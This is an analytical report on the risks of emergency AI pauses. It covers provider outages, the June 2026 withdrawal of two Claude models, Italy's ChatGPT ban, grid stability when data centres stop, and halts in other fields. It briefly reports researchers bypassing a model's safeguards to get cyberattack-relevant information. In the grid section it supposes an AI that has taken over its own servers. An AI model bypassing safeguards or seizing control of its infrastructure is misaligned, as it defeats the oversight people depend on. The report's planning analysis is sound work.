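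At 15 requests a minute, an orderly queue would have cleared all 100 in about seven minutes. The remedy was to make each request wait a random time so they no longer arrived together. A paying customer would have a much higher limit than a free account, but a pause would also displace far more than 100 requests. Large providers have similar trouble inside their own systems. OpenAI found that automatic retries had worsened an overload of its login system in April 2026.

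When two providers are reported to have failed at once, people often suspect that one brought down the other. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that users moving from Claude had caused a ChatGPT outage. Outsiders would have difficulty finding such evidence, because only the providers can see where their traffic comes from.

After a Claude outage in early June 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks shared the Financial Stability Board's concern about the complexity of using several providers, but thought automatic switching between them could be worthwhile in some settings. It also advises customers to monitor the quality of an AI's answers as well as whether it responds, which would help catch silent failures.

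### Several providers down together

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to be down at once.

| Company | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
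| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | About 14:43 | About 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for at least half an hour, according to company records reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google's records showed no incident.

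OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to a routing error, although ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, as one would expect if their users had switched to it and overloaded it. Nobody has shown that the three outages had a common cause. CircleID reports that the large cloud companies showed no major failure at the time.

The Memphis outage affected more than Grok. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) describes the company's apology to others that used its computing power. AI companies can therefore share a data centre while competing for the same customers. An order to close that data centre would affect all of them, even if it targeted only one company's model.

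Customers whose backup plan was to switch between two of these providers faced much the same problem whether or not the failures were connected. Even so, this was a mild test, because ChatGPT's main failure lasted about half an hour and many of the errors affected only some users. No recorded event has stopped all the leading providers completely, or even for a full working day.

The outage of 18 November 2025 did have a known common cause. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. A file its software used to recognise bots grew too large for the software to handle, and machines across its network failed when they loaded it. ChatGPT was among the services disrupted worldwide, Oh and colleagues note, and news coverage focused on how much people now relied on AI for daily work.

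The fault was in the connection between users and the AI models, not in the models themselves. A second AI provider would not have helped if it also used Cloudflare. Customers couldn't easily tell from an error message whether the model, the provider or the connection had failed. In a deliberate pause, a provider could at least tell its customers what had stopped and whether an older model was available.

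### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars successfully crossed thousands of junctions without working lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

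This event did spread from one service to another. The power cut disabled the traffic lights, the dark lights prompted a rush of requests for remote help, and the waiting cars held up other people's journeys. Waymo's remote staff could handle occasional problems at separate junctions, but there were too few of them when hundreds of cars might need help in the same hour. This wasn't a pause, since nobody had switched off the AI, but a pause could expose the same weakness.

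### June 2026: two models withdrawn in one evening

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest example so far of an emergency pause. It began with a dispute about whether people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. A researcher at the British government's AI testing institute wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a way to bypass them that would work across many kinds of request. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the US Treasury Secretary about it.

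David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. The two sides therefore had a short period in which they might have agreed on a narrower step.

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Issued under export-control law, it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. All of Anthropic's other models remained available.

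Anthropic strongly disputed the reason. It said the government's letter gave no details and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, and the government published little that others could use to check it.

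The government's order was meant to exclude foreigners, but Americans lost access too because it is difficult to restrict an AI service by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE. Similarly, a relay disconnects a healthy line because it can't distinguish an overload from a short circuit. A provider that has to act within hours can only separate customers in ways its systems already support. If it hasn't recorded which customers are hospitals, for instance, it can't exempt them.

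Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies carrying out vital research had lost access overnight, which was the most serious loss reported. His statement concerns research and doesn't show that any patient's treatment stopped. CEPA reported that network defenders suffered too. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using models they had helped to build, which could have slowed any work on the disputed flaw.

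Older Claude models and competitors' services stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to either. An older Claude model would probably have been the easier choice for most. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers chose each option, how many waited, or how much work they lost.

Both models had been available for only three days when they were withdrawn. Most customers had been using something else the week before and could return to it. Few organisations could have rebuilt an important service around a new model in that time, and staff had no time to lose old skills. Withdrawing a model that had run inside hospital software for two years would be a much harder test, even if the order and the timing were the same.

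The models were unavailable for more than 18 days. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day. Fable 5 was available in Copilot again by late July. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that during a fault that lasted about two hours on 29 July, up to 21% of requests for Fable 5 failed, but Copilot's other models remained available.

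The political effects may last longer than the loss of service. A European Commission spokesperson said that contingency measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Two French politicians called the withdrawal a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral, a Paris company that has released several open-weight models. An emergency stop that customers consider unfair could therefore push some of them towards AI that is harder to stop.

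### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because it found that the service violated privacy law, not because of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. Few organisations had built ChatGPT into their operations at the time, so the ban mainly affected people who used it as a personal tool.

Two studies found conflicting effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban on programmers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the records of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The records ran from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' output, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.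 Once access returned, their reviews, discussions and reports of problems increased by 9.6%.

Bonabi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) that compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. The study found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most output from having it.

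The studies covered different periods, which could explain why only one found an overall loss. In the first four days, many programmers would have been finishing work they had already planned. The results for beginners are harder to reconcile. Some people could also have got round the ban with software that hides their location, but Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and found it unlikely to have changed their results much.

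The 6.4% loss in Italy is much smaller than the one-third drop in new trading programs that Wu found, but it is an average over all the developers in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT. Wu studied a specialised group in 2025 and 2026, when AI wrote far more code. The Italian figure therefore probably underestimates the effect of a pause today, and Wu's group is probably too specialised to represent programmers in general.

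Investors expected the ban to hurt companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI fell about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms during the ban. Shares of smaller firms did worse. Share prices reflect guesses about the future, including the chance of further restrictions, so the 9% doesn't measure output lost in those four weeks.

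### Six months to remove Claude from the US military

The American military gave itself far more time to stop using Claude. Early in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, the Pentagon put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models without restriction for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed up to six months to switch suppliers, so the government planned to keep using Claude for months while describing Anthropic as a security risk.

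Officials set the six-month limit, and the work might have taken less time or more. The Pentagon was also responding to a dispute over terms of use, and it might have acted much faster if it had believed Claude was about to cause a disaster. The same government expected Anthropic to comply at once with the order of 12 June, but those models were three days old and easy to replace. If a model already built into military systems had to stop that quickly, only fallbacks already in place would help.

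## Could switching off AI data centres destabilise the power grid?

Nobody has yet shut down AI data centres on a large scale, but data centres in Virginia have disconnected from the grid without warning several times since July 2024. The largest event, in July 2026, removed about 3,800 MW of demand. None of these events caused a blackout, though in the largest one the first disconnections apparently triggered others.

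### Why losing demand is dangerous

The generators in large power stations spin in step with the grid's frequency. When demand suddenly falls, steam or water keeps pushing their turbines as hard as before. The surplus energy speeds up the generators, and frequency rises across the connected grid. Controls called governors then reduce the generators' output, but a generator already running at its minimum can't go lower. If frequency keeps rising, generators trip (disconnect automatically). Losing a few helps, since the grid has too much generation, but losing many at once would turn the surplus into a shortage.

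Voltage also rises, mostly near where demand fell, and can trip equipment, as it did in Spain in 2025. Power flows change as well, because a power station that had been supplying a nearby data centre now sends its output elsewhere. *Engaging with Large Loads*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, explains that this can instantly push the lines out of the area past their limits. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has therefore lowered some of its operating limits in advance, which limits how much the power stations behind those lines can send out.

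Grid companies have historically planned for losing large generators but not for losing a large amount of demand at once, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids.

### Stopping the model or cutting the power

If a provider stops inference, the servers stay on, and the idle chips, storage, network equipment and some of the cooling keep drawing power. Suppose a site uses 100 MW when its chips are busy and 40 MW when they are idle. Stopping inference then cuts the site's demand by 60 MW, or by less if the provider gives the chips other work, such as training. The real proportions vary from site to site.

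Disconnecting the site from the grid removes all 100 MW of demand, but it doesn't stop the AI, because batteries take over at once and backup generators start. A government that switched off the power line to stop a dangerous model would cause the largest possible disturbance to the grid, and the model would keep running until the fuel ran out or somebody inside shut it down.

Virginia's data centres also switched to backup power, without being instructed to, and kept computing. These events are therefore good evidence of how a grid reacts to a sudden loss of demand, but they provide no evidence of how customers would manage without AI.

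### July 2024: controls that counted to three

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so utilities often set a line to reconnect itself, and this one made three attempts from each end. The fault was still there every time, so the grid experienced six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but during each one the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

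About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate points of load at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. The data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, and no utility equipment had disconnected them.

NERC talked to the owners and found that backup systems reacted in different ways. Many use batteries, which power the computers while the voltage is low and return them to the grid moments later. Others use a heavy flywheel to keep the power flowing until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back by hand. Some sites also count voltage dips. After a set number within a set period, typically three in a minute, the controls move the site to backup power, where it stays until somebody reconnects it.

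The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to bring it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid, but warned that the risk would grow with the size of such losses.

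Counting to three dips is a sensible rule for a single building, since repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come, but it caused trouble because so many buildings followed it. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, a data-centre power engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames companies for copying the same designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the utilities' reconnection settings. Europe's small generators had a similar weakness in 2006, when many of them disconnected at about the same frequency.

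### July 2026: one loss leads to another

Virginia lost about 1,500 MW again on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which runs the grid there and in other mid-Atlantic states. The loss on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large.

At 07:56 that morning, part of a conductor pulled free from a 230-kilovolt line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents early findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. Dominion suspects that the bolts on a connection were improperly tightened. Relays again cleared the fault as designed. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the drop in demand raised the voltage. About a minute later, another 1,099 MW of demand left the grid. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures.

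PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage that followed the first. Dominion's timeline shows that the last failed attempt to reconnect the line came ten seconds before the second loss, so another voltage dip may have contributed. If PJM is right, this was a small cascade, because the second group of data centres would have stayed connected had the first not disconnected.

An emergency pause could begin the same way. As the paused sites stopped drawing power, the voltage would rise, which might cause data centres that the order didn't cover to switch to backup power. The grid would then lose more demand than planned.

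This time the grid coped well. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and within four minutes operators had connected reactors to lower the voltage further. PJM brought its imbalance between supply and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. However, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors detected the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

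### How much Texas can lose at once

A sudden loss of demand matters more on a smaller grid, because fewer generators share the adjustment. Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, while most of Texas has its own. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes a loss in Texas in December 2022 that was about as large as the one in Virginia in 2024.

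| Event | Demand lost | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 2022 | About 1,600 MW, a tenth of it from large electronic loads | 60.235 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW, all from data centres | 60.047 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW from data centres | 60.092 Hz |

Grid frequency rose five times as much in Texas as in Virginia in 2024, and two generators tripped. The Texas event happened at 3:50 a.m., when fewer generators are usually running.

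ERCOT has since tried to work out how much demand Texas could safely lose at once. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that frequency changes fastest when the grid has little inertia, meaning little spinning mass. But those times are usually windy or sunny, so many wind and solar plants are running and can quickly cut their output. ERCOT therefore searched its records for a time with moderate inertia and as little ability as possible to reduce generation. It chose 2:47 am on 12 March 2024 and assumed that the lost demand would not come back.

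In September 2025 ERCOT (2025) was using a limit of 2,600 MW. By June 2026 the limit was 3,200 MW, and ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) warned that a disturbance affecting any of four groups of large customers could cause a loss above the limit if they used all the power ERCOT had approved for them. None of the four groups uses that much yet. The largest such loss ERCOT had recorded by mid-2025 was 432 MW, but ERCOT noted that no severe fault had recently struck where these customers are concentrated.

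*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) sets out ERCOT's proposal to make 3,200 MW a formal planning limit. ERCOT considered adding transmission equipment and paying for very fast cuts in generation, but concluded that the equipment would not solve the problem in most of the cases it tested and that the fast cuts would not be effective. The remaining options are to make data centres less sensitive or to limit how much power they may use in one area. Since June 2025, Texas has also required new projects to connect so that no single fault cuts off more than 1,000 MW.

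ERCOT calculated its limit for accidents in which one fault knocks out nearby electricity customers. An order to stop AI throughout Texas would reach every site in the state at the same moment, so the total demand lost matters more than the size of any one group of sites. Most AI customers would find the middle of the night a convenient time to lose service, but that is when ERCOT found its grid least able to cope with losing demand.

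### NERC's alert of 4 May 2026

NERC can issue alerts at three levels: Level 1 only provides information, Level 2 recommends specific steps, and Level 3 sets out steps NERC considers essential. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) summarises the answers to a Level 2 alert issued in September 2025. The answers showed that grid companies had no specific procedures for the problems large data centres pose. NERC followed up on 4 May 2026 with a Level 3 alert about "computational loads", which include AI data centres, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

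NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions to address faults and rapid growth. Most would also help with a pause.

| Action | What grid companies should do | Use in an emergency pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modelling | Collect data on each site, including its backup settings and how fast its demand can fall and rise | Shows how quickly each site could ramp down |
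| 2. Studies | Find areas that could become unstable, and losses of demand that would break planning limits | Shows how much AI can safely stop at once |
| 3. Changes | Review a site again if it grows, alters its settings or takes on a very different kind of work | Keeps those estimates up to date |
| 4. Commissioning | Test new sites, where possible at full load and at no load | Gives a rehearsal of the site's shutdown |
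| 5. Protection | Fix problems that make sites drop off during ordinary faults | Makes it less likely that unpaused sites leave too |
| 6. Recording | Install fault recorders at the sites | Provides evidence afterwards |
| 7. Communication | Set up direct contact with the sites and give them instructions to prevent emergencies | Provides a channel for advance notice |

The actions in the alert aren't binding, and grid companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. On the reporting form, they could say that they would make a change after 2028 or had no plans to make it. NERC will anonymise the answers and pass them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and there seems to be no public summary yet.

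On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. An earlier draft would have started at 20 MW. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November.

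NERC's first standards deal mainly with connection requirements and data. They leave out "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC expects to cover ride-through in 2027. Texas has had a ride-through rule since 1 August 2026, but it exempts most existing sites.

Ride-through would have prevented much of what happened in Virginia. It would do less in a pause, because a company that deliberately stops its chips removes their demand however well its equipment tolerates a fault. It would still help keep other sites connected while the voltage changed. For the paused sites, the most useful rule would limit how fast they may deliberately reduce their demand. In its alert, NERC asks grid companies to find out how fast each site can reduce its demand, but it doesn't set a maximum.

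### How fast frequency would rise

A standard formula gives the rate at which frequency begins to rise after a sudden loss of demand:

rate of frequency change = f0 × P / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, P is the demand lost, and S is the combined capacity of the generators that are running. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. The 2 is there because the energy in a spinning machine grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% rise in speed takes about 2% more energy.

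Suppose S is 80 GW, H is 4 seconds and f0 is 60 Hz. A sudden loss of 2.6 GW then changes the frequency by 60 × 2.6 / (2 × 4 × 80), or about 0.24 Hz per second. The table also shows a grid five times as large. All these numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular grid.

| Sudden loss | With 80 GW of generators | With 400 GW of generators |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 GW | 0.24 Hz per second | 0.05 Hz per second |
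| 3.2 GW | 0.30 Hz per second | 0.06 Hz per second |
| 10 GW | 0.94 Hz per second | 0.19 Hz per second |

At 0.94 Hz per second, frequency would pass 60.5 Hz in about half a second if nothing responded. No operator could act in that time, and many governors would only be starting to act.

The formula describes only the first moments. It leaves out governors and batteries, which would soon slow the rise in frequency, and electric motors, which draw more power as frequency rises. It also leaves out generators that trip, which could turn the surplus of power into a shortage. Its largest omission is voltage. In Virginia, operators were switching equipment to control the voltage while frequency stayed within a tenth of a hertz of normal. On a very large grid, high voltage around the data centres is probably the more urgent danger, while on a smaller grid such as Texas's, frequency matters at least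 as much.

If the same 10 GW ramps down evenly over 30 minutes, demand falls by about 333 MW a minute, or less than 6 MW a second. Governors can follow that easily, and operators have time to turn generators down.

### How much demand sits in one region

The location of the paused sites has little effect on grid frequency but a large effect on voltage. Fifty paused sites would cause a large voltage problem if they were all in one county, but only small local ones if they were spread across fifty.

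Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Wharton puts their maximum demand at about 4,250 MW in and around Loudoun County and 2,190 MW in the Prince William area, or roughly 6,400 MW in total if both peak together, which they may not. Data centres account for about 27% of the earlier record demand in Dominion's area.

Those figures cover all data centre use, including websites and company databases. There seems to be no public figure for the AI share, so any estimate has to be a range. If a third of the 6,400 MW is AI, and stopping inference removes 60% of what those sites draw, a sudden pause would remove about 1,300 MW of demand. If half is AI and the sites disconnect from the grid entirely, the loss is 3,200 MW. The region has survived losses of both sizes. The main uncertainty is whether other data centres would also disconnect, as they seem to have done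 in July 2026. The AI share is also likely to grow.

### What ramping down and advance notice would remove

Shutting the data centres down over half an hour would remove nearly all of the danger from rising frequency on a large grid. PJM recovered from an unannounced loss of about 3,800 MW in nine minutes, so it should be able to handle a planned reduction of 333 MW a minute easily. Texas might need a slower shutdown at night.

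Ramping data centres down gradually also helps control voltage, because operators can connect reactors and disconnect capacitor banks as demand falls. Operators also have to choose which power stations to shut down, and a bad choice could remove generators that were holding the voltage down. To choose well, they need to know in advance which sites will stop, when, and how much demand each will remove. Without notice, they would see demand falling but not know how far it would fall.

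Some of the channels for this already exist. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, reports that during a heatwave on 2 July 2026, PJM warned that it might order large customers to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. PJM didn't need to use the measure, which was meant to have data centres help a grid that was short of power. An AI company about to pause its systems could use the same contacts to warn PJM.

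A provider could stop a dangerous model within seconds without causing a sudden drop in power demand. It could give the chips meaningless calculations to do, then reduce those over half an hour so that demand falls gradually. This works only if the provider still controls its own servers. If intruders or the AI itself has taken over, staff may have to cut off both grid and backup power immediately.

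Even then, the grid could probably withstand losing one site, or a few in different areas, since operators already plan for faults that disconnect hundreds of megawatts. The serious danger comes from cutting off many large sites within the same few seconds without telling the grid operator. A government could avoid that in almost any emergency by instantly cutting off only the sites that are out of control and ramping down the others.

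## Have emergency halts in other fields contained trouble or spread it?

Stock exchanges, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators have far more experience than AI companies in stopping dangerous activity at short notice. Some of their halts ended the trouble within minutes, while others moved it elsewhere or led to more halts.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered almost as quickly. Much of the selling was in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm.

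At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the exchange's own account, describes the pause as a defence against runs of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale lowers the price, which can trigger the next stop order. If these orders would push the price too far, the software holds all trades for a few seconds, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.

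The price reached its low for the day at that moment and then began to rise. Selling eased and more buyers came in, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Little about the companies can have changed in five seconds, so the pause may have worked by interrupting a chain of automatic sales. One case can't prove this, because the price might have been about to rise anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

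Some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, but other exchanges didn't. Orders went to those exchanges, where there were few buyers. Less than two minutes after the NYSE slowed trading in Accenture, a large consulting firm, its shares sold for one cent. CME Group gives 3M as another example, but by CME's own timings, 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE acted.

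CME Group had an interest in blaming the share exchanges, but the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, also said that differing rules had made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. An AI provider that paused alone would similarly divert requests to other companies, possibly ones with weaker safeguards.

### August 2015: the same funds stop again and again

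The exchanges later adopted a common rule for halting single securities. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain that every exchange stops trading in a security for at least five minutes if its price stays at the edge of an allowed band for more than 15 seconds. For most securities, the band was 5% or 10% on either side of a recent average price, and these percentages doubled in the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

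On 24 August 2015 prices fell sharply as the market opened, and the rule caused 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one. About 80% of such products had no halts, while the others averaged more than three each. Trading in one fund was halted 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

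A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need current share prices. The NYSE opened some shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of an SEC research note. So traders had trouble judging what many funds were worth. But the price of a fund that tracked Nasdaq companies also swung wildly, even though all the shares it held had opened on time.

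Gerig and Murphy found that funds were more likely to halt if trading in them had surged or if other traders had withdrawn their standing orders. The quarter of funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that moved with it least. So the first halts seem to have been caused mostly by a common shock rather than by one another.

There is better evidence that halts contributed to later halts. The SEC's analysis compares three funds that track the S&P 500. In two, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual width. The third halted twice, and between the halts its gap exceeded 250 times the usual width. This is still only suggestive, because whatever caused the halts may also have widened the gap. Options on a halted fund (contracts to buy or sell it at a fixed price) stopped trading when the fund did, and even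 outside the halts they more often lacked firm prices.

ICI, a trade body for investment funds, judged that the halts worked but that the exchanges hadn't coordinated how they would reopen. If a security reopens at a poor price, it can soon hit the edge of its band and stop again. At the time, other exchanges could resume after ten minutes even if the security's home exchange hadn't yet set a new price. The remedy, recorded in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), was to make other exchanges wait for the home exchange unless it had a technical fault. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges reported stable reopenings since the change, but acknowledged that no day like 24 August had tested it.

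A separate breaker would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7%, but it wasn't triggered. A fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, while the official index fell only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for shares the NYSE hadn't yet opened. The disruption had delayed the information the breaker depended on. A rule that paused AI after a set number of confirmed incidents could fail in the same way if the people confirming them fell behind.

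### Market-wide breakers in China and the United States

China introduced a market-wide trading circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), trading stopped at about 13:13 on the first day, prices plunged again when it resumed, and the market closed early.

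The circuit breaker closed China's stock market again three days later. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) puts the first halt that day at 9:42 and the closure at around 10:00. The first halt lasted until 9:57, so the market can have been open for only about three minutes before it closed. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that China suspended the breaker the same day.

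Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them and so trigger it. China's rule gave them a strong reason to rush, because once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the breaker failed to stabilise the market, delayed the process by which trading settles on a price, and increased volatility. Other researchers who studied prices within the day disputed that there was a magnet effect. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* notes that in earlier studies of daily limits on single shares, prices sped up more as they neared the upper limit than the lower one. If fear of being trapped were the main cause, one would expect prices to speed up more near the lower limit.

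The American breaker has triggers at 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two each stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, examines all four halts.

| Date | Trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
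|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

Each time, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading, along with about 900,000 kinds of option. Futures stopped about a minute later because CME Group didn't receive the automatic messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call that the NYSE had opened as prices neared the trigger, and then halted futures trading manually. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

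The market never reached the 13% trigger, though it came close on 16 March. Part of that day's fall came in the last 35 minutes, when a 13% drop could no longer have stopped trading, so the magnet effect can't explain that part.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market and did no harm. Its members run the exchanges or trade on them, but an independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. It reports that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest. The US central bank was also cutting interest rates and supporting lending that month, which makes it harder to tell how much the halts contributed to the later recovery.

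The first two triggers for trading halts were six percentage points apart in the United States and two in China. That may explain much of the difference in how the halts turned out, although the two markets also differed in many other ways.

A published trigger for an AI pause could create a similar rush. Customers who saw that a pause was close might hurry to finish large jobs or copy their data, which would add load just before the shutdown. Attackers using the model would have the same warning. It might be safer to tell customers exactly what will happen in a pause without revealing the precise signal that will start it.

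### Landing 4,500 aircraft

On 11 September 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) emptied the country's sky of civil aircraft for the first time outside a planned exercise. By 9:03 am hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, gives the sequence that followed:

1. At 9:06 controllers in the New York region stopped departures there.
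2. At 9:08 they ordered aircraft already flying in the region to leave it. Flights bound for New York from the Washington and Cleveland regions also had to stay on the ground.
3. At 9:26 the FAA stopped departures across the whole country.
4. At 9:45 it told every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

The controllers stopped new flights before they brought down those already in the air, so the number they had to handle could only fall. About 4,500 aircraft were flying when the national order came, and all but the hijacked ones landed without accident. Dwyre (2021) says in *Shutting Down the Sky* that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 pm, but AIN reports that the last landings were after 2 pm.

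The FAA had a plan for such a shutdown, written with the military in 1971, but AIN reports that the officials in charge probably didn't know about it. They improvised, and their actions closely resembled the plan. They could do this because they were using an organisation that already worked every day. The 9/11 Commission describes a national command centre that managed daily air traffic and worked closely with 22 regional control centres. Pilots and controllers had landed aircraft thousands of times, and the weather that morning was excellent.

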